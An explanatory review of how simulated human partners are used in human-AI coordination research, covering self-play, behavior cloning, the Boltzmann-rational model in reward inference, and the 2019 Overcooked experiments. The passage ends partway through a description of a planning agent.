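# Simulated human partners in human-AI coordination research, and what happened with real people

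## What a simulated human is and where it enters an experiment

Human-AI coordination research studies how an AI system and a person can do a task together, such as running a kitchen in a video game, sharing a road, or dividing up goods after a conversation. In many of its experiments, a program or formula called a simulated human takes the person's place. Some simulated humans are neural networks fitted to recordings of people, some are copies of the AI system itself, and some consist of a single equation for how people choose.

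Researchers use simulated humans because learning systems need more practice than people can supply. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules alone, is an extreme case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go. Cooperative games need less practice, but still more than people can supply. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With one of the paper's training methods, each agent practised for 5 to 11 million timesteps, depending on the kitchen, or roughly 12,500 to 27,500 games of 400 timesteps each. Pairs of people recruited online produced 12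 to 17 usable recordings per kitchen, about 18,000 timesteps, less than half a percent of the practice one agent received.

Testing takes fewer games than training, but it needs people again each time the agent changes. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) paid 60 online workers an average of $37.50 each and collected 1,175 negotiation games between a person and a language model. Because of the cost, they tested only every second version of each model with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used other programs as a "cheap proxy" for people to decide which agents to test with humans, then recruited 114 participants. Tests with cars and robots also risk accidents. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) point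 out that a proper comparison of methods would require machines to fail in front of real people.

### The working vocabulary

An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation. For example, a driver might follow the policy of always braking at amber unless the car is already at the line. The *reward* is a number based only on what the designers chose to count, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

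In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. For *behavior cloning*, researchers record human play and fit a model that predicts a person's next action from the situation. The model imitates people's actions without modelling the purpose of those actions. It picks up the habits in the record and has little basis for predicting actions in situations that the record lacks.

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners. Someone whose flatmate never salts the pasta water learns to salt it, but with a flatmate who already does, the same habit makes the pasta too salty. In a simulation, the partner is the simulated human. If researchers train an agent through self-play and then pair it with people, the agent's copies also served as simulated humans during training, even though nobody set out to model a person.

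### Training partner, test partner, assumption

A simulated human can enter an experiment in three places, and a mistake in it does different damage in each.

A simulated human can serve as a *training partner*, which an agent practices with. Carroll and colleagues divided their human recordings into two sets and cloned a model from each. They treated one clone as part of the game environment and trained an agent by trial and error to score well beside it. The agent's skill then depends on what the clone does. If the clone never leaves a plate on the counter, the agent doesn't learn how to respond when a partner does. A poor training partner need not spoil the experiment, though, because researchers can still test how well the finished agent plays with real people.

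When a simulated human is the *test partner*, the agent's score comes from playing with it. In their simulations, Carroll and colleagues used the other clone for this. They called it the human proxy, meaning a model fitted to human play that stands in for people in testing. An error in the model is more serious here, because nothing inside the simulation can reveal it. Using a separate clone means the agent is not tested with the partner it trained with. But both clones were fitted by the same method to play from the same pool of players, and Carroll and colleagues thought the training clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person.

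Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with three groups of simulated partners: a behavior clone, a varied set of skilled self-play agents, and untrained agents that act more or less at random, included to check how their agents cope with weak players. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes 16 self-play partners of differing style and skill for training and another 16 for evaluation. The same procedure generates both sets, so the evaluation tests whether an agent copes with unfamiliar partners of a familiar kind. If the procedure never produces a partner who stops to think for three seconds, the evaluation doesn't test how the agent copes with one.

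As an *assumption*, the simulated human makes no moves at all. It tells the researcher how to read what a person did. The usual setting is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants (a reward function) from their behavior. In the driving study by Swamy and colleagues, the driver's reward has the form

r = θ · φ,

where φ lists features of the situation, such as distance to the other car, position in the lane, forward progress and smoothness of control, and θ holds the weight that the driver gives to each. The method assumes that the driver picks the plan with the highest total reward, and looks for weights that would make the recorded driving come out best. Suppose a driver keeps a long gap to the car in front. On this assumption the driver must care a great deal about distance. If the real cause is slow reactions, the inferred weight is wrong, and the robot now has a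 false belief about what the driver wants. Much of the field uses a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are likelier but not certain.

One study can use simulated humans in several of these places. Swamy and colleagues recorded the behavior of a simulated driver and tested their robot car with that same driver. In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), a human proxy serves as the "ground truth" and generates a dataset as if 20 pairs of participants had come in for a user study. Behavior cloning then produces a model from such data, and an agent trains as a best response to that model. Any quirk of the proxy can pass into the model and then into the agent.

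### Why cooperation exposes a wrong model of the partner

AlphaZero trained only by playing against itself and beat the strongest chess program of its day. Self-play systems have also beaten human experts they never met in training. If a copy of the agent is such a bad model of a person, why could these systems still beat people?

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees. In each, the AI agent first chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

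The competitive tree is a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize the score and the human tries to minimize it. If the agent goes right, the human can hold the score to 3 by going left. The agent's left branch looks worse if the human replies well, so the agent goes right and expects 3. But its model of the human is wrong. The human mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7, which is 4 points more than it expected.

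The other tree is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. The left branch leads to the best outcome, 8, if the human then chooses correctly. The agent assumes the human will do so and goes left. The human mistakenly goes left too, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The difference holds for other rewards too. The agent's reward is u(a, b) when it plays a and the human plays b. In the competitive game, the agent picks the a that maximizes the minimum of u(a, b) over b. The reward it predicts is a lower bound, because any other reply from the human gives it the same or more. In the common-payoff game, it picks the a that maximizes the *maximum* over b, and the predicted reward is an upper bound, because any other reply gives it the same or less.

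A wrong model of the human can still hurt an agent's results in competition. An agent that had known about the human's weakness might have done better than 7. But the error goes unnoticed because people who see a list of wins don't check whether any could have been larger.

In the cooperative tree, the agent needs to know how likely the human is to make the error. If the human makes the good reply with probability p, going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, on average. Suppose the right branch were worth a guaranteed 4. Left would then be better only if p were above 3/7, about 43%. An agent that assumes p is 1 would go left even if the true p were lower than that.

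Coordination can also fail when neither partner makes a mistake, because they may have learned different conventions. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two people walking toward each other in a corridor, who can pass on either side. If each run of self-play settles on a side by chance, every agent passes its own copy perfectly, but two agents from separate runs collide half the time. The same thing can happen in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) examines a miniature version in which a signal can come to mean "play a" in one training run and "play b" in another.

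*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that in a balanced two-player zero-sum game, sound self-play methods find a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. These methods offer no such guarantee for cooperation with people, even with unlimited computing power, because there may be endlessly many workable conventions and people use few of them. For example, an agent that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

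Diplomacy, the game Bakhtin and colleagues studied, allows something close to a controlled comparison. Seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to take it. An earlier self-play agent called DORA, trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player, purely competitive version. In the full game it did very well with copies of itself and poorly with other agents. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore anchored self-play to a behavior clone. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to λ times the distance between its policy and the cloned one. A large λ keeps play close to human habit, while a small λ leaves the agent freer to pursue reward. The agent treated other players as having higher values of λ than its own, which brings its policy nearer to a best response to people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had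 one program and six humans, two versions of the agent had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

However, mixed teams of people and self-play agents have done well in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues reply that those agents may have been strong individual players that did not need to coordinate much. That is plausible, so a high team score alone does not show whether an agent can work with people.

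### Putting someone else in the same place

The simulated human is part of the experimental apparatus, so a result may come from it and not from the method under test. Any such study therefore raises the question of whether its conclusion would hold with a different simulated human, or a real person, in the same role.

In 2019, Swamy and colleagues used a simulated driver to test an inference method that relies on an assumption about the driver's goals. When the driver behaved exactly as assumed, the method needed less data than a neural network that predicted the driver's actions with no assumption about goals. They then altered the driver so that the assumption was false. The method still performed surprisingly well, but this was partly luck, because its wrong predictions still led a planner with a short horizon to good actions. In an earlier version of the task, where the robot car tried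 to make a driver move out of its way, most wrong predictions had led to the correct plan. The method's robustness to a bad human model therefore depended partly on the task. The researchers had also invented the altered drivers themselves, and they acknowledge that these drivers might not differ from the assumption in the ways that real drivers do.

Replacing the program with a person can also raise the score. The negotiation game of Liao and colleagues has a fully cooperative version, in which both players receive the sum of their points. Before any training on the game, the language model GPT-3.5 averaged 0.7 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with people, who steered it around its errors. Self-play training raised these averages to 12.1 and 11.6, so practice with copies carried over to people in this game. The model had already learned from human text, so it probably didn't have to invent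 a language. But the match was less close than the two averages suggest. The score with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round of training, and after ten rounds the model reached agreement in 91% of games with itself but 64% with people. Human mistakes explain only part of that gap.

The strictly competitive version went worse, contrary to what the game trees might suggest. The models got better at reaching agreements with themselves but did not improve against GPT-4, a different model. In the competitive tree, an agent is guaranteed a minimum score only if it has found the best worst-case strategy, and competitive training alone does not ensure that it has.

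A simulated partner can make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports such an underestimate in planning conversations, where pairs of language models scored lower than a model paired with a person. The model playing the user also has to be competent, because its failures lower the assistant's score.

With language models, a researcher can change the simulated human by editing a prompt, and can easily do so by accident. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reviews research finding that the behavior of simulated participants shifts with the underlying model, the persona, the phrasing and even the order of the options. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that simulated samples also tend to vary less than human ones and to resemble a typical respondent, and it advises repeating results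 across model families and versions. Such repetition can show that a finding does not depend on one model, but not that it holds for people, because several models may depart from human behavior in the same way.

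## The noisily rational human in reward inference, up to 2018

The simulated human that is a single equation comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. This is useful when engineers cannot write the reward down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off competing aims. An inferred reward also helps when circumstances change, because an agent that has inferred a driver's reward can use it to plan a route in a new town.

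Reward inference works backwards from a person's actions to their reward function, so it needs an assumption about how people choose actions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) used the simplest one, that the person always takes the best action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes two problems with this assumption. First, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behavior. Second, people make mistakes, so often no reward function makes their recorded behavior both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

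### One equation for human error

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes. It gives the probability of each action as

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)).

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes a in s. Q(s, a) is the action's value, the total reward the person can expect after taking a in s and choosing well from then on. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every action a′ available in s and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers often leave out the sum and write that P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)).

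The rationality parameter β sets how strongly an option's value affects the chance that the person picks it. At β = 0, the person picks at random. If one of two options is worth 1 unit more than the other, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

Under this equation, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is plausible. But each decision is independent of the others, so mistakes don't form a pattern. Suppose A is worth 2 units more than B, and β is 1. The person then picks B about 12% of the time, and picks it ten times in a row less than once in a billion attempts. An observer who trusts the equation and sees ten Bs in a row will conclude that the person prefers B. That is probably right for someone choosing lunch, but it may be wrong for someone who is trying to quit smoking and keeps having cigarettes.

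### From choice theory to machine learning

Psychologists and economists used the formula long before machine learning researchers did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's economics prize, contrasts two interpretations of it. In the psychological tradition of R. Duncan Luce, who published his model in 1959, choice is random, so the same person with the same options may choose differently on another day.

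McFadden reached the formula in 1974 from the opposite premise. In his model, a person always takes the option with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only part of that utility. The analyst may know a bus's fare and travel time, for example, but not that the passenger dislikes the driver. If the hidden parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the analyst's best prediction takes exactly the exponential form. The constant in the exponent, which plays the role of β, is inversely proportional to the spread of the hidden part. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the method drew on work in psychology by Luce and others.

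So a low β can mean that the person is erratic or that the observer is poorly informed. The difference hardly matters for forecasting how many people will take the bus, but it matters a great deal for an assistant. If a person picks A over B 80% of the time, the other 20% may be mistakes that the assistant should prevent, or good decisions made for reasons the assistant can't see.

Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options also doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes the bus half the time, and the bus company then paints half its buses red. If an analyst lists red and blue buses as separate options of equal value, the formula gives each of the three options a third. The predicted probability of driving falls from 50% to 33%, although nothing the commuter cares about has changed. The economist Gerard Debreu raised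 this kind of objection to Luce's model in 1960.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir brought the exponential formula into a Bayesian treatment of reward inference in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They described the constant β as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and compared the result to a Boltzmann distribution in physics, with 1/β as the temperature. They used the formula because it satisfied their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". The formula gives every action some probability, so a single mistake cannot rule out the true reward. It represents every kind of human error with one number.

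Ziebart and colleagues came to a similar formula by another route. They wanted a probability for each whole path that a driver might take, and required only that the average features of the predicted paths, such as miles of interstate or the number of left turns, match the averages in the recordings. Many distributions do this. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what the averages require. The result is

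P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f),

where f lists the feature totals along the path and θ again holds their weights. There is no separate β, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. The method is also convenient to compute. When actions have predictable results, the search for the best weights has no false peaks, so a program can simply keep adjusting them in whichever direction improves the fit.

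The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Say there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a stretch of road before they split. If the driver chooses by value at each junction, as in Ramachandran and Amir's version, the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In the maximum-entropy version, each route gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider this an advantage, since paths with equal rewards should be equally likely. But their version has the bus problem too, because adding a trivial variant of one route takes probability away from all the others. Which version describes a driver better depends on whether the driver decides at each junction or chooses a whole route.

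### From choices back to wants

The inference itself takes four steps. Suppose someone chooses between A and B ten times and picks A eight times.

The researcher lists candidate rewards and gives each a starting probability, the *prior*. In an example with three candidates, A is worth 0, 1 or 2 units more than B, and each candidate has a prior of one third. The Boltzmann formula, here with β = 1, gives the probability of each choice under each candidate. For each candidate, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the ten recorded choices to get the likelihood of the whole record. The researcher then multiplies each likelihood by the candidate's prior and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate given the data.

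| How much more A is worth than B | Predicted chance of picking A | Likelihood of the ten choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 | 8% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0059 | 49% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0051 | 43% |

Ten choices have nearly ruled out indifference but can't separate the other two candidates. With thousands of choices, the posterior would settle on the difference that reproduces the observed frequency. If the person picks A 80% of the time in the long run, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Under the formula the odds equal exp(β × difference), so

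difference = ln 4 / β.

The difference is 1.39 units at β = 1 and 0.28 units at β = 5. Both values fit the data perfectly, and more choices of the same kind won't show which is right, because the data determine only the product of β and the difference. The econometrics textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* explains that, in general, multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves every choice unchanged, so analysts set the scale by convention.

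Setting β by convention does no harm if the same β applies to every choice. But suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time in a hurry, with β = 1, and picks C over D 80% of the time after careful thought, with β = 5. A researcher who assumes one β for both will infer that the two preferences are equally strong, when the preference for A over B is actually five times as strong.

Real tasks have too many possible rewards to list, and finding the values Q for each one requires solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew random samples from the posterior. They also proved that an agent that is unsure of the reward minimizes its average loss by acting on the mean of the posterior. Their calculation assumes that the expert is trying to maximize reward rather than exploring, and that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, but people who are learning a task violate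 both assumptions.

The experts in their main experiments were programs. One learned its task by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, even though neither program followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so it tolerated some mismatch. But both programs acted close to optimally, and neither had human-like biases.

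Ziebart and colleagues used data from real people. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested their predictions on 7,403 trips kept out of training. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved predictions noticeably, while the choice between the two noise models made little difference. Accurate route predictions don't confirm that the inferred weights were what the drivers cared about, though, because nobody had an independent record of that.

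### Errors that form a pattern

Between 2015 and 2018, several researchers argued that this gap between predicting people and knowing what they want was more serious than it looked. One reason they gave was that people can make the same error repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats deviations from the best choice as random noise would infer that this person prefers to smoke.

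Evans and colleagues kept the exponential formula but allowed their simulated person to have false beliefs and to be impatient. They modeled the impatience as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and a larger k means more impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the person prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. When day 30 arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

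This changes what a researcher can infer from the same behavior. In one example, a diner goes to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip takes a detour that avoids passing the donut shop. The usual model infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. With impatience included, the model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, because someone who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to avoid the donut shop.

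Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible. The result is stronger evidence against confidently inferring a preference for donuts than it is for a preference for the café. In another experiment, 120 people each saw one trip, after earlier trips that suggested the diner liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In these experiments real people judged an imaginary diner, so agreement between them and the model shows that its inferences resemble people's, not that either are correct.

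In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last. Waiting slightly lowers the reward, so a perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never. After she has waited six days, the noisily rational model puts the probability that the paper is worth less to her than the effort close to 1. When she finally writes it, that probability jumps back to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left is that she behaves very erratically. Under a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the probability that she doesn't care never gets high.

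Missing information can cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes full knowledge may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, it may infer that they enjoy resetting them. The diner, Alice and the people in these examples are all invented, chosen to break the Boltzmann assumption. The examples show how inference can go wrong, but not how often or how badly it does with real people.

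### Why better predictions do not solve the problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that collecting more data and fitting a more accurate model of people would not be enough to infer what they want. He supposed that researchers had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and needed only to work out, roughly, what the person wants. He considered even this version of the problem wide open.

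The difficulty comes from wanting an AI system to do better than the person it learns from. With a perfect model of someone's behavior, the system can imitate them, mistakes included, but to improve on them it has to distinguish their mistakes from the rest of their behavior. The model of error therefore determines what the system will do differently from the person, and Christiano calls it "the main affair." Predictive accuracy can't determine which error model to choose, because two models of a person can predict the same actions and disagree about which are mistakes.

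Steinhardt and Evans add that a wrong account of someone's behaviour may even predict it better than one closer to the underlying mechanism. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors in its details would make it less accurate than the first. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that how people work reveals their purpose, for example through which chapters a student chooses to read. But they point to language modelling, where systems that treated sentences as plain sequences of words had predicted text better than systems built on grammatical structure.

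*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a formal version of this worry. It models a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward into behavior and so contains all the person's skill and bias. Suppose a woman always orders tea instead of coffee. She might want tea and choose well, want coffee and reliably choose the wrong drink, or want nothing and order tea by reflex. All three explanations fit every order she will ever place. In general, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward.

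Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the behavior must contain enough information to generate it, and a short extra instruction can turn that information into an empty explanation, such as "she does this and wants nothing". Empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. Another short instruction reverses both the reward and the planner, so the account in which she wants tea and chooses well is about as simple as the one in which she wants coffee and chooses badly. The proof requires a programming language in which these instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

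Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a human being is *more* complex than the empty ones, because it would have to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between and within cultures. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right about this, a preference for simplicity favors the wrong answer. Even if they are wrong, simplicity cannot rule out the reversed explanation.

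The Boltzmann formula excludes the reversed explanation only because researchers require β to be positive. In a single choice, changing the sign of both β and the values leaves every probability the same, so someone with β = 1 who wants tea behaves exactly like someone with β = −1 who wants coffee. Requiring a positive β amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise, which no amount of behavior can establish, a normative assumption.

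### How much modest assumptions can do

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about people except that simple explanations are better, but researchers can assume more. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that "minimal assumptions" about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will allow researchers to infer the rest. People face the same ambiguity when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, yet they often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions, which a machine could also use. The donut study is a small example, since its model came closer to human judgments after the researchers added false beliefs and impatience to it.

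Steinhardt and Evans also mention the possibility of giving more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This replaces a full theory of human error with the narrower assumption that reflection reduces error. They say that turning the idea into a workable and safe algorithm is a challenging problem.

Christiano accepts that the plain noise model can work for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. The purpose of the inference also matters. Ziebart and colleagues' method guarantees that if the reward depends only on the listed features, an agent that reproduces the average features of the recorded driving will do as well as the drivers did, even if it has the wrong weights. An assistant that only has to match people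 can therefore tolerate a poor account of their errors, but the guarantee doesn't help one that has to correct people's mistakes.

The practical reply also holds only if small errors in the assumptions lead to small errors in the inferred reward. The example of the 99 days of boring work suggests that they can lead to large ones. Skalse and Abate later studied this question mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

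## Overcooked in 2019: the same agents with a human model and with people

In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent doesn't need reward inference to work out what its partner wants, because the rules fix what earns points and both players earn the same. The agent still has to anticipate what its partner will do, but a model that only predicts actions might be enough for that. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training with such a model helps, first with a human proxy as the test partner and then with 60 people.

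Their version of the game became a standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner the agent never met in training, without practicing together first. Zhang and colleagues still test their own agents in the five 2019 kitchens and with a behavior-cloned proxy. Small decisions about how to build a simulated cook therefore matter well beyond the original paper.

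### The game and its kitchens

Carroll and colleagues wrote their own version of the 2016 video game Overcooked because existing test environments were not designed to make coordination hard. They also wanted a game that agents could master by trial and error, which makes it easier to tell a failure to coordinate from a failure to learn the game.

Two cooks move around a grid where the only items are onions, dishes and soups. They put three onions in a pot and wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook. One of them then takes the soup out with a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. At each timestep a player moves in one of four directions, stays put, or chooses "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. The onions and dishes never run out. A test game lasts 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups delivered.

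The five kitchens require different things of a pair. The table also gives the number of human games that Carroll and colleagues kept for each kitchen and the lowest score they accepted.

| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Human games kept | Lowest score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and collide easily | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | 17 | 280 |
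| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel between opposite corners and can block each other | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint plan | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around, but this is not obvious | 15 | 180 |

In one situation in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, an agent loses points because it wrongly predicts what its human partner will do. The person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs onions. The person has the shorter route for filling pots and the agent has the shorter route for delivering soup, so the best plan is for the person to turn around and fetch an onion while the agent gets a dish. But anyone watching would guess that the person is about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes a perfect partner goes for a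 dish anyway, so both cooks end up trying to serve the same soup.

### Two models of the same players

The human recordings came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who played in pairs for about 1,200 timesteps per game. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that ended early or scored below a cutoff, which they describe as roughly what one person could earn alone. A lone cook earns nothing in Forced Coordination, so the cutoff of 160 for that layout must have been chosen on some other basis.

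Discarding the weakest games is reasonable if the aim is a useful training partner, since an agent would learn little from a clone of someone who wandered off. But it also means the clones represent a narrower range of people. An agent that scores well with the proxy has shown that it can work with a model of fairly competent, willing players.

The training clone and the human proxy were small neural networks, each fitted to a random half of a kitchen's games. Each half contained only six to nine games, and each game yielded two recordings, one per cook. Carroll and colleagues also tried a more elaborate imitation method, in which a second network learns to tell imitated play from real play, but behavior cloning worked better.

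Both networks received 64 numbers describing the current moment, such as the positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the pots relative to the player. The researchers chose these by hand to help the clones cope with situations missing from the small set of recordings. The numbers include nothing about what happened earlier in the game, so if a partner has blocked the clone's path five times, the clone responds as it would have the first time.

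The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. As far as they could tell, this did not otherwise change the clones' behavior. But the rule gives both clones a habit that people don't have, and it applies even when standing still makes sense, as it may beside a pot that has nearly finished cooking.

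The last choice was which clones to use. For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues fitted five training clones and five proxies from different random settings, then picked one of each by hand. They wanted the proxy to score slightly higher than the training clone, because the proxy stood in for a person and a clone usually plays worse than the person it imitates. The reasoning is sound, but it meant the researchers themselves decided how much the test partner would differ from the training partner. Each kitchen had 25 possible pairs, and the published scores come from one of them. A less similar pair might have given the agent trained with the clone a harder test.

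When paired with their own copies, most of the clones did about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) later used the same proxy and attributed its limited ability to the quality and quantity of the human data.

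### What each agent practiced with

Carroll and colleagues trained and tested a separate agent in each kitchen, so no agent had to work in an unfamiliar one. The agents differed mainly in their partners.

The self-play agent trained with itself. In population-based training, three agents trained with one another, and the weakest was periodically replaced by a copy of the best with slightly different training settings. Training with several partners might be expected to help an agent cope with a new one, although this population was small and all three agents had the same network design.

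The human-model agent practiced with the training clone, using the same learning algorithm as the self-play agent. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well and let the clone collect the points. The researchers therefore began with pure self-play and gradually replaced it with the clone. In Cramped Room, the change began after 500,000 timesteps and was complete at 3 million. In Forced Coordination, they used the clone throughout because both cooks have to contribute before either earns anything.

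The training clone also played the agent's part. This imitation agent does what a person would probably do in its place, without trying to score well with its particular partner. The last two agents were planning programs, which search for good sequences of moves instead of learning them.

No agent in the paper uses the Boltzmann-rational human model used in reward inference. For their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, Carroll and colleagues compared their method with a noisily optimal human model, but they left the comparison out of the published version.

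### Scores with the proxy

Each learning agent played 100 games with the proxy in each kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues averaged the scores over five training runs. The self-play and population-trained agents had done extremely well when paired with themselves, but they scored far lower with the proxy and struggled to match even the imitation agent. The human-model agent did much better than both.

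A low score with the proxy could simply mean that the proxy is a poor cook. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy itself. Its score is an estimate of the best that anyone could do with that partner, and they called it the gold standard. It splits the self-play agent's loss into two parts:

(score with itself − score with proxy) = (score with itself − gold standard) + (gold standard − score with proxy).

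The first part comes from having a weaker partner, and the second from playing in a way that doesn't suit that partner. Only the second is a failure of coordination. As expected, the gold standard was lower than the self-play agents' scores with themselves, but their scores with the proxy were well below the gold standard. The human-model agent came closer to the gold standard, and its remaining shortfall reflects the difference between the clone it trained with and the proxy it was tested with.

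The result also depended on the cooks' starting positions. Swapping them made the most difference in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two cooks have different jobs. With one arrangement in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy even outscored two self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the job the proxy did there was hard to learn by trial and error. If so, the human recordings supplied that skill as well as a prediction of the partner's habits.

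Carroll and colleagues also described where the self-play agents lost points in these games, though they present their descriptions as speculation about what they saw and did not count how often each behavior occurred. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When the partner filled the bottom one, the agent waited for a soup from the top pot that nobody was delivering. In Coordination Ring, they usually expected everyone to move in the same direction around the ring for a given part of the job. The human-model agent used both pots, and when it carried onions it tended to take whichever way around the ring its partner left free. When it carried a plate to collect a soup, though, it kept to the shorter path even if its partner was in the way.

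### A planner that needed the exact model

The first planning program worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, made its own first move, observed what the partner had done, and planned again. Because it could plan from any situation, it avoided the mistakes a trained network makes in unfamiliar ones. Its weakness was that each new plan assumed the partner would play perfectly from then on.

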